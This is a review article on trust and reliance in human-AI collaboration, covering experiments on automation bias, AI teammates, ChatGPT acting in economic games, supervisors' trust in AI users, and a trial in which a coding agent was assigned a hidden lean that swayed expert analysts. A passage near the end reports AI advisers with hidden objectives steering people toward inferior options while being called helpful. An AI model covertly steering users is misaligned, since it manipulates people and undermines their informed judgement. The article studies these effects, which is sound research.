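# Trust, design and integration frictions in human-agent collaboration: what controlled experiments have found

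## Trust, reliance and how experiments measure them

Human-agent collaboration is work that people and AI agents do together. A programmer and a coding agent may change the same software, or an analyst may hand an agent half of a report and write the rest. Researchers in psychology, economics, computer science and human factors (the study of how people operate machines) run experiments on such pairs. They test whether people accept the agent's good work and catch its mistakes, and whether the pair gets better or faster results than either would alone.

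An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with limited human input. A chatbot replies to a person's messages, and the person then transfers the reply to their work. A copilot runs in the application where the person is working and suggests the next piece, such as the next few lines of a program, while the person stays in charge of the task. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, describe agents that can read, write and edit a shared document as a human teammate would, without waiting for a person to start each exchange. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that coding agents can inspect a code base, modify its files and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that others review before anyone merges it.

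The same product can often work either way, so the label matters less than who reviews the output before it takes effect. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper with no measurements, gives the example of a software fix. A developer who reads the fix before accepting it has a chance to catch an error. If the agent commits the same fix without review, a subtle error may go unnoticed until the software fails in use.

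### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In this field, trust is a person's belief or feeling that the agent will do the task well. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes, checks or rejects the agent's output. The distinction comes from research on older automation such as autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. By "agent" they meant any machine or person acting on someone's behalf. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

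Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. A client can distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

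Appropriate reliance means accepting output that is right and rejecting output that is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting or redoing right output. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these two failures misuse and disuse, and they traced much disuse to false alarms. A warning system for a rare fault will give mostly false alarms unless its designers account for how rare the fault is, and operators learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without considering the job left for the human.

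Lee and See argue that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do, which they call calibrated trust. Their examples show people trusting automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

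In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent, monitoring an automated system less closely, when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Both groups also showed automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it or follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias. A person who starts an agent and turns to other work while it runs is in the situation where complacency occurs, but this evidence predates AI agents by more than a decade, and experiments still need to test whether it applies to them.

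*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system, in this case a language model, and their tendency to follow its recommendations. Attitude and behaviour were therefore only loosely linked, with the questionnaire accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). The behavioural measure also covered following any advice, whether good or bad.

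### A hundred outputs, twenty of them wrong

Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Because each question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer has the right one. One user accepts every answer. Other users check the answers, and each of them rejects 20.

| User | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Right answers at the end |
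|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Checks perfectly | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Rejects 20, all of them right | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

All three checkers have an acceptance rate of 80%, but they finish with anywhere from 60 to 100 right answers, so you can't judge how well someone checks from the acceptance rate alone. Poor checking is also worse than none, since the user who rejects at random finishes with 12 fewer right answers than the user who never checks.

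*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the general case of this arithmetic. It shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, a person can be more accurate than the AI only by accepting a share of its outputs greater than twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. That threshold is 60% for the agent above and 80% for an agent that is right 90% of the time, so the more accurate the agent, the less often its user can overrule it and still improve on its decisions.

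Like the acceptance rate, a trust questionnaire does not show whether a user can tell the agent's correct outputs from its errors. A user who accepts everything might rate the agent six out of seven because its work looks polished. A user who catches every error might give the same rating because the agent is usually right and its errors are easy to spot. Measuring whether trust is calibrated does not solve this problem. Someone who knows that the agent is right 80% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust, but still does not know which 20 in every 100 outputs to reject.

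Researchers who report only final accuracy can also miss differences in how people rely on an AI. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation added to an AI system that is right 70% of the time. Both raise users' accuracy from 50% to 60%, so they look equally good by that measure. With one, users accept fewer recommendations than before, and every one they accept is right. With the other, users accept nearly all recommendations and reject only correct ones, so every rejection is a mistake.

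The obvious remedy is to count responses to right and wrong output separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented the advice. But participants corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study found no sign that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

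Even separate counts leave something out, namely what the person would have done unaided. Someone who accepts a right answer may have recognized its merit or may simply have held the same view already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to answer first, then show them the advice, then let them revise. They discard the cases in which person and AI agreed from the start and compute two proportions from the rest:

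- when the person was wrong and the AI right, how often the person switched to the AI's answer;
- when the person was right and the AI wrong, how often the person held firm.

This two-step procedure is now standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found that 20 used it. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, which limits how far their results apply to professionals. One drawback of the procedure is that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. It also fits agents badly, because people don't usually write a whole program by hand before deciding whether to accept the agent's version.

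The yes-or-no assumption also fits agents poorly. A report can have sound figures and a faulty conclusion, and rejecting it doesn't give the user a correct one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest measuring how much of the output a user keeps or edits, tracking reliance from turn to turn, and planting errors to see which users find them. Experimenters know where the planted errors are, but these may not resemble the errors an agent makes on its own.

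Some tasks have no correct answer, such as when analysts must reach a judgement with an agent to which researchers have randomly assigned an opinion. In these tasks, researchers cannot define overreliance as accepting wrong output. Ibrahim and colleagues would judge such cases by outcomes, so that a person overrelies if they lean on the AI and fail to get the result they wanted. This definition is workable, but it makes overreliance depend partly on luck, because someone who follows a sound recommendation that turns out badly counts as having overrelied.

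### Experimental designs and confidence intervals

Measuring reliance well is half the job. The other half is finding out what changed it, and for that researchers need a fair comparison.

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the treatment. With enough participants, the groups will be alike in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in results points to the treatment as the cause. Ju and Aral, for example, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work in human-human or human-AI teams. This reasoning applies only to what researchers randomize. Ju and Aral also recorded how much work participants delegated instead of doing themselves, but participants chose how much to delegate. Any link between delegation and quality could therefore reflect the kind of person who delegates.

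A within-subject experiment has each participant work under every condition. A slow reader is slow with both versions of an interface, so differences between people cancel out and a small sample can be informative. However, participants can learn or tire as they go, and an error under one condition can make them check more carefully under the next. Experimenters usually vary the order of conditions to spread these carry-over effects evenly, but this does not eliminate them.

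Firms seldom adopt tools at random, so the best available evidence about them is usually quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers look for a fair comparison in events they did not control. One such method is difference-in-differences. If firms that adopt a coding agent go from 100 finished changes a month to 130, while firms that have not yet adopted it go from 100 to 110 over the same months, researchers subtract the second rise from the first and attribute the remaining 20 changes a month to the agent. This is right only if both groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount, which may not be true if firms buy agents because they are already expanding. Researchers can check that the two groups moved in parallel before adoption, but they cannot observe how the adopters would have done afterwards without the agent.

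Chance makes the estimate uncertain in any study design, and researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval entirely on one side of zero is good evidence about the direction of the effect. If the interval includes zero, the direction remains uncertain, but this doesn't show that there is no effect. The interval accounts only for chance, so a huge study with an unfair comparison will have a narrow interval around the wrong number.

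### Combining humans and AI before agents

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, gives the broadest picture of people working with AI before agents arrived. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after receiving input from an AI.

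Vaccaro and colleagues made two comparisons using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Humans with AI did clearly better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = -0.23, 95% interval -0.39 to -0.07), and chance is an unlikely explanation because the whole interval is below zero.

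Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show how both results can hold. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Across all the pooled studies, combinations did better than the stronger party alone when that was the human (g = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, which is the skill that separates the perfect checker from the random one in the table above.

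The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, combinations fell short of the better party (g = -0.27, interval -0.44 to -0.10). In creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19, interval -0.09 to 0.48). That interval includes zero, so the pool does not establish a gain for creation, but it does establish that the two types of task differ. One possible reason is that creating something involves many parts, some routine enough to leave to a machine, whereas in most of the decision tasks the human and the AI each made the entire decision. However, the evidence on creation is thin, with 34 results, about a tenth of the pool. Only three of the experiments gave humans and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

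Results varied far more between experiments than chance would produce, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The comparison with the better party is also slightly unfair to the human-AI team, because whichever party scored higher alone may have done so partly by luck. Where law or safety requires a human to decide, the AI alone is not an option, so the relevant comparison is with humans alone.

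The same pattern appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies and pooled 420 papers, all on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = -0.35, interval -0.52 to -0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The authors checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each step. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the pool will tend to lag behind the newest systems.

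In a change from 2024 that bears directly on agents, experiments in which humans and AI divided the work showed better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues do not claim that dividing the work caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. They call for controlled experiments to test whether it did.

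## Trust in AI teammates and in colleagues who use AI

A person who splits a job with an AI agent has to take some of the agent's work on trust, as with any colleague. In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) ran two preregistered experiments to test whether people trust an AI teammate less than a human one in the same role.

In the first experiment, 247 pairs of students at a German university played a product team at a smartphone company, with one student as the designer and the other as the software developer. Each pair planned a fitness app by text chat and had to agree on one of three options for each of 12 decisions. Each partner had six facts that the other lacked, and each fact pointed to one correct option, so a pair that shared everything could get every decision right. Pairs earned more money for better decisions.

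Georganta and Ulfert told about half of the designers that the developer was an AI, but another student played the role because AI systems could not yet hold a natural enough conversation. All the developers, including those whose partners knew they were human, practised the same rules for writing like a chatbot, such as sticking to the facts and avoiding emotions. The developers therefore wrote in much the same way to both groups, and the main difference was whether the designers were told they were working with an AI.

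The designers then rated their cognitive and affective trust in their partners. Cognitive trust is confidence that a teammate is competent and reliable, while affective trust rests on a personal bond, such as feeling free to talk about difficulties. The designers also reported how strongly they identified with the team. The second experiment added a marketing expert to each team, making 106 teams of three from the German university and a Dutch one. Both the designer and the marketing expert rated the developer.

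| Average rating | Pairs, "AI" developer | Pairs, human developer | Trios, "AI" developer | Trios, human developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in the developer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust in the developer (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Identification with the team (seven-point scale) | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.30 | 5.28 |

In pairs, the AI label lowered cognitive trust and identification by more than chance would readily explain, but the gap in affective trust could be due to chance. In trios, none of the differences was clear. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that someone working alone with an AI may struggle to see the pair as a group, and they recommend introducing AI teammates into teams with at least two humans.

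I would not lean on that recommendation yet.

Georganta and Ulfert tested the two team sizes in separate experiments and did not randomize people between them. By a rough calculation from the published averages, cognitive-trust gaps as different as 0.30 and 0.02 would occur by chance a little under one time in ten even if team size made no difference. The gap in affective trust was wider in trios than in pairs. The evidence from the planned analysis of pairs is also weak. Georganta and Ulfert attributed part of the loss of trust to designers judging the "AI" less trustworthy, but the interval for that effect (-0.26 to -0.004) barely excludes zero, and the paper's table of correlations shows almost no link between the label and those judgements (0.01).

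The developers' ratings show a further problem with the design. In pairs, students playing an AI developer trusted their partner less (3.57) than those playing a human developer did (3.85), though all of their partners were human. *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) incorrectly describes this as developers giving higher ratings when their teammate was human. If pretending to be an AI changed how the students felt, it may also have changed how they wrote, in which case the designers were reacting to more than the label "AI".

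### Games in which ChatGPT decides for one player

An AI can also act for one person in dealings with another. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, March 2026) brought wide attention to an experiment reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 2,905 people recruited online played two-player games for money, with five games in all. In some conditions chance determined whether ChatGPT took over one player's decision, and in others that player chose whether to hand it over. Either way, ChatGPT's gains and losses went to a real person.

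In the trust game, the sender has five tokens and can pass two of them to the receiver. The experimenters triple those two to six, and the receiver decides how many to return, so the sender gains only if more than two come back. The share of senders who passed the tokens was 74% when a human receiver would decide and 62% when ChatGPT would decide for the receiver. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, cooperation fell from 56% with a human to 49% with ChatGPT. In the ultimatum game, players offered a human an average of 4.81 tokens out of ten and ChatGPT 4.53. Choices in the other two games shifted the same way. Experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the effect, and neither did adjusting ChatGPT to the personality of the player it represented.

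This wariness was only partly justified. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so players who expected betrayal were wrong. In the trust game, it often returned little, and senders lost money on average when it took over at random. People's own choices became less generous when AI was involved, but ChatGPT's were generous enough that average expected payoffs rose in the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Petrova therefore overstates the result by writing that AI involvement led to worse outcomes for everyone.

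Other participants did not know whether a human or ChatGPT had made their partner's decision. They behaved much as people did towards a known human, scoring 0.71 on an index of how far their choices raised payoffs, compared with 0.69 for those facing a known human. They expected others to delegate often, so they had not simply overlooked the possibility of AI. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people in doubt act as if they face a human. However, the design of the experiment may also explain the result. Participants who knew about the AI made two decisions side by side, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have prompted them to treat the two differently, whereas those left uncertain made only one decision.

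Players who could delegate their decisions to ChatGPT did so 38% of the time when their partner would know and 41% when the partner would not. The rate varied by game, from 24% to 51% when the partner would know. These figures probably overstate the appeal of letting ChatGPT decide, because players who delegated did not have to write a justification for their choice. Separately, 647 raters tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, and in most games they did no better than guessing unless they could also read the justifications.

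### Supervisors and employees who use AI

In these games, ChatGPT replaced a person's decision. At work, an employee more often uses AI to help produce work that carries their own name. In a 2026 paper in The Leadership Quarterly, Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman studied how supervisors respond. They ran six studies, according to Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Using AI at Work Harms Managers' Trust in Employees* (2026). Five were economic games in which trusting another person affected the participant's own earnings, and the first two had 392 and 601 participants. In the sixth, a field study, academic supervisors assessed real work by their graduate students.

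The most widely repeated result is that supervisors trusted 68% of employees who worked unaided and 24% of those who used AI. According to *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026), supervisors knew whether an employee had used AI when they decided whether to trust the employee's report, but they did not judge the quality of the work. The 68% comes from only one of the six experiments. The two percentages therefore measure how supervisors in that experiment responded to knowing whether an employee had used AI. They do not show that reports written with AI were worse, or that managers in ordinary firms reject three quarters of them, since a manager who has worked with someone for years has much more to go on.

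It is also unclear from these figures whether the supervisors were mistaken. Some extra caution would have been sensible if AI had made the reports less accurate, but if it had made them better, supervisors were underrelying on their colleagues by turning down good work.

Blizovsky reports that supervisors penalized AI use even when the organization allowed it, and that the penalty shrank only when the organization explicitly encouraged AI use, where it was no longer statistically significant. Tangermann writes that the penalty persisted even where employers encouraged AI. Blizovsky's article includes a chart on this point credited to Bigman, so its version is more likely, though a statistically insignificant penalty may still be real.

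Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar penalty outside the relationship between supervisor and employee. In their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people trusted a person less after that person disclosed using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Examples included an instructor who graded with AI and a job applicant who used it for a cover letter. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* reports that rewording the disclosure did not remove the penalty. In an article for The Conversation (2025), the researchers suggested that a workplace where AI use is normal and accepted might reduce the penalty, which is consistent with the policy result from Meyers and colleagues.

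People also think less of supervisors who rely heavily on AI for their messages. In a survey of 1,100 US professionals covered by HR Dive, more than eight in ten considered supervisors sincere when they used a little AI help, but between 40% and 52% did when supervisors relied on it heavily.

### Why employees might hide their AI use

If supervisors trust people less for using AI and cannot easily detect it, employees have a reason not to disclose it. This is an inference from experiments that measured how supervisors responded, not what employees chose to reveal. The larger the loss of trust, the stronger this incentive could be. For example, a supervisor might trust 68% of reports that appear unaided, 24% of those with declared AI use, and none found to have hidden it. An employee who hides AI use would then be trusted more often than one who declares it, as long as the chance of discovery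 is below about 65%. Real employees risk more than this example assumes, because a supervisor who discovers hidden use may also doubt their later work or discipline them.

Dvorak and colleagues tested something close to this and found that secrecy raised delegation by only three percentage points. Their players were strangers who would never deal with each other again, so they had no reputation to protect. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes a study by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers that links workers' reluctance to disclose AI use to mistrust within the organization.

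Concealing an agent's work would also make review harder, because a reviewer who does not know that an agent wrote part of a report cannot give that part the extra checking it may need.

### What stated trust predicts about behaviour

People's stated trust in AI is somewhat related to how they act. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players who considered AI trustworthy changed their choices less when they faced ChatGPT. Participants on average rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, yet those who could delegate decisions to it did so about 40% of the time. People can be wary of an AI that acts for someone else and still find it convenient to use one themselves.

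Trust ratings had little relation to performance in Georganta and Ulfert's teams. Pairs with an "AI" developer performed about as well as the others, despite lower cognitive trust. Across all pairs, the correlation between cognitive trust and performance was 0.18, so trust accounted for about 3% of the variation in performance. In trios, the correlation between trust in teammates and performance was close to zero. Trust may have mattered little partly because the researchers gave the developers correct information, which left a suspicious designer few errors to catch. To test whether distrust helps people catch mistakes, researchers need an agent that is sometimes wrong.

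The experimental settings also limit how far these results apply to work. Georganta and Ulfert's sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the students could not see each other. Dvorak and colleagues gave players no feedback between games, so players could not learn how ChatGPT behaved, and the version they used, from January 2023, is far behind current systems. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people to respond to an imaginary new teammate, without any interaction. In a real job, people see a colleague's work repeatedly and may have to use an agent they distrust.

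In a newer trial, *The Impact of AI on Team Cooperation*, Huang, Long and Pi (2026) planned to have 400 people play Guandan, a Chinese card game for two teams of two. After a test round, some players keep their partner, while others get a new human partner or a real AI. Some also learn how well their partner did in the test round. The researchers record perceived trust and how people play, so they can check whether players who say they trust the AI also cooperate with it. However, they registered the trial only after its listed end date, and the registry shows no public data.

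## Analysts whose agent was randomly assigned an opinion

Some of an analyst's decisions have no right answer to check against. Two competent analysts may measure productivity differently and both be able to defend their choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

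Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a randomized trial published in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each judgement call.

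Assigning the agent's opinion by coin flip made it possible to measure the agent's influence even though neither option was wrong. The flip was unrelated to which option was better, so analysts who decided independently would have agreed with the agent about half the time. Agreement well above half means that the agent influenced them.

### The task and the agent's instructions

The board of Greenfields, a fictional cooperative, had to decide whether to expand or end an advisory service for its member farms. About 40% of members had enrolled, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The board wanted to keep the service only if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but did not define productivity. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that each analyst had to submit an estimate of the effect, a confidence interval and a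 recommendation.

On the way there, the analysts faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with both options:

1. What to measure: crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs.
2. How to compare farms: by difference-in-differences, or by comparing outcomes directly and adjusting for other differences between the farms.
3. Which farms the estimate covers: those that had enrolled, or the full membership.
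4. How to weight the farms: equally, or by how much each one produces.
5. What to recommend: roll the service out, or discontinue it.

新智元 reports that each of the first four decisions could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. For instance, a service that persuaded farmers to buy more fertilizer might raise the yield per hectare but lower the yield per dollar spent. On the fifth decision, analysts could also suggest a compromise, such as a one-year trial.

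The agent received its side through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions hidden from the user. The prompt told the agent to treat the assigned side as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and defend it with the strongest case the data allowed. It also forbade the agent to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let the agent change its mind if the evidence clearly contradicted the assigned side.

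### 86% agreement and a 72-point effect

Herdagdelen and colleagues found that analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions. They also report this same result as a 72-percentage-point effect of the agent's lean, with a 95% interval of 60 to 83.

Suppose that 90% of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 18% choose it when the agent favours the alternative. The effect of the lean is the difference, 72 points. In the first group 90% agreed with the agent, and in the second 82% did, since everyone who did not choose yield per hectare chose the agent's option. The average of 90% and 82% is 86%. Whenever the two groups are the same size,

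agreement = (1 + effect) / 2 = (1 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.86.

Analysts would have agreed with the agent 50% of the time even if it had no influence, so 86% overstates how often the agent determined their choice. 新智元 makes this mistake when it warns of an 86% chance that AI takes over the user's mind. The 72% is a better estimate. If no analyst chose an option just to oppose the agent, then analysts would have chosen differently on about 72% of decisions had the coin landed the other way. On the other 28%, they would have made the same choice either way, and the coin matched half of those choices.

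The agreement rates for individual decisions come from 新智元's report. The effects follow from the formula above, assuming equal groups.

| Decision | Chose the agent's side | Effect of the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the farms | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | 81% | 62 points |

How to compare farms is a standard problem in causal inference, and all the analysts had passed a test on the subject. Even on this question, the opinion randomly assigned to an analyst's agent made a difference of more than 60 points.

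In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst then switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues report a difference of 53 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The comparison is fair because a coin flip decided whether the agent would disagree, but 38 cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

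### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation itself. When it favoured rolling the service out, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). That misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. But with only about 25 analysts on each side, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The researchers also tested whether the agent pulled analysts towards a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate, and found a difference of 23 points that could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

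The effect was probably smaller partly because little remained to decide by then. Analysts could compare their estimate with the board's threshold, but the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to in advance, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been correct 61% of the time.

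That 21-point gain needs to be replicated with new analysts. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, which leaves about three analysts for each, and a pattern in so few people may not hold up. The logic is still sound, because an agent that influences what an analyst measures, and on which farms, can change the recommendation without arguing for one.

### Speaking first and arguing one side

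On 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had one on record, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and on 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People's estimates tend to move towards the first number they hear in a discussion. Similarly, once someone has proposed a solution, others tend to adjust it rather than start afresh.

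The comparison with anchoring fits only partly, because anchors can work even when they carry no information, whereas the agent gave relevant reasons. The researchers also suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet when the agent spoke, so it would have been helping them form a view more than changing one they already held.

Some evidence also suggests that the agent did not need to speak first to influence the analyst. In the 38 cases where the analyst spoke first, the analyst ended up on the agent's side 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 94% of the time when it agreed. If those situations were equally common, the average would be 77%, which is lower than 86% but still far above 50%. The researchers did not randomize who spoke first, so analysts who volunteered an opinion may have differed from the rest, perhaps by holding firmer views.

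### Persuasion, indifference or deference

The analysts may have gone along with the agent because it persuaded them. Most later repeated its arguments as their own reasons, and it is reasonable to move towards an option after hearing a good argument for it. But the agent could make a good argument for either side. An analyst who heard only one could not judge which was stronger, and a careful analyst would have asked for the other. On 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so if the agent persuaded them, it did so after they had heard the argument for only one side.

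Indifference is another plausible explanation. If both options are defensible, an analyst loses little by taking the one offered. The cooperative was fictional and the analysts were new to farming, so they had little reason to care how the farms were weighted. Indifference explains the 60% switching rate less well, since those analysts had already stated a preference, though it may have been weak. Even when analysts are indifferent between two methods, the choice can do harm if the methods can lead to opposite recommendations.

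People also follow AI advice when the options are not equally good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options such as fitness trackers before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. They multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight, and in each type of scenario at least three quarters of participants still called them helpful. Indifference between two good options cannot explain that result, but it is weak evidence about the analysts because Claude Code had instructions to stay honest, whereas these advisers had a hidden objective.

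Deference would mean choosing an option because the agent recommended it, regardless of the reasons it gave. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued against the plan on two of the decisions. According to 新智元, which cites a post by Tamkin, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The reply sounds like deference, but it is too short to show whether the analyst had weighed the reasons the agent gave.

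Herdagdelen and colleagues do not answer the question. Researchers could answer it by having some agents state a preference without reasons and others give reasons for both options without a preference. If the preference alone moved analysts nearly as much as the full argument, deference or indifference would be the better explanation. Researchers could then raise the stakes to see whether indifferent analysts began to check.

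The analyst's motive makes little difference to someone reading the finished report. The report carries the analyst's name, but the analyst would probably have made the opposite choice if the agent had been randomly assigned a different opinion.

### Felt ownership and measured influence

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the other. They could no longer see their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. (It is a coincidence that 77% is also the share of decisions on which the agent spoke first.)

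Of the analysts, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to 新智元, this includes the 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own. IT之家 counts the 35% as a separate group, but the total would then be 87%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's phrase "more than half".

The agent's influence did not show in analysts' confidence either. Analysts rated their confidence in their conclusion from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had sided with the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73.

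The evidence does not establish that experts follow the agent without noticing, as the German headline has it. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and the researchers already knew that everyone had used the agent, so an analyst might have seen no need to mention it. Nearly half did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts gave that rating only for the decision on which the agent's direct effect was smallest, so a sense of ownership was partly justified. The agent argued openly, although Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result classic subliminal manipulation, according to 新智元. Only the coin flip that assigned the agent's opinion was hidden, and KIberblick reports that no analyst suspected it.

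The answers do show that people's accounts of their work are a poor guide to an agent's influence. Turner reaches the same conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI. The Transmitter describes a similar finding from an experiment with estate agents that involved no AI. Researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings, and experienced estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

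Records of who decided what may have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credited people with about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan. An AI model made these attributions by reading the transcripts. If an analyst types "use yield per hectare" after the agent has argued for it, the transcript may show a human decision even though the agent's randomly assigned opinion determined the choice. How often this happens is unknown, and most of the sessions involved software, where decisions may differ in kind.

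IT之家 reports that how far the agent swayed analysts did not reliably depend on their research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. The result for trust fits the weak link between stated trust and behaviour in earlier experiments. However, a sample of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences, such as those between novices and veterans.

### Analysts who worked without AI

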